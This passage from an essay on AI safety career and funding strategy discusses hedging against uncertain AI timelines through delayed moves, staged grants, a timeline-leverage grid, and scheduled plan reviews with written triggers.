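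The researcher could therefore join the experimental team for two years and reconsider at the end of 2028. How much this lowers the theory's chance of being ready in time depends on the length of the delay. In the earlier example of a slow timeline centred on 2045, starting the ten-year theory two years later lowers that chance from 79% to about 73%. Losing six percentage points may be worthwhile for two years of work that would matter if AI came soon. The loss would be larger if the theorists' group closed in the meantime for lack of staff, or if the researcher lost the mathematical skills the theory needs.

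Funders can commit in stages too. They could pay the theorists for three years and promise more if the group solves a stated problem by then. But very short grants would push the group towards quick results and drive away people who want to work on hard problems, so each stage has to be long enough for theoretical progress. The best split also depends on what everybody else is funding. Ord suspects that people already working on AI risk may lean further towards short timelines than hedging requires, though he can't see everything they are doing. If he is right, a few more theorists could be worth more than the same number of additional experimenters, even to a funder who expects AI fairly soon.

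A reader of Delaney's post suggested finding work that is useful on several timelines by drawing a grid, with actions down the side, timelines across the top and a rough rating of leverage in each box. Secure systems for restricting what a model can do would probably rate well in every column, while detailed plans for using today's techniques would probably rate well only in the first. The grid could also show timelines where leverage is high but few people are working.

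Reviews should be regular but infrequent. Benjamin Todd, replying to Elmore, advised against changing plans from month to month, though he thought the large shift towards earlier dates between 2022 and 2024 should have made many people reconsider their plans. The end of 2027 would be a natural date for a first review, because by then the AI Futures Project's latest forecast will have succeeded or failed. By early 2029, a new US presidential term will have begun, and growth in compute may have started to slow.

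The researcher should write down now what would change the plan at each review. For example, they might move to the theorists at the end of 2028 if AI still needs people to choose its research problems and developers have begun to replace the transformer. If AI is doing most of the research at the leading companies by then, the researcher would stay with the experimental team, or help the theorists put their work so far into a form that an AI could continue and a person could check.
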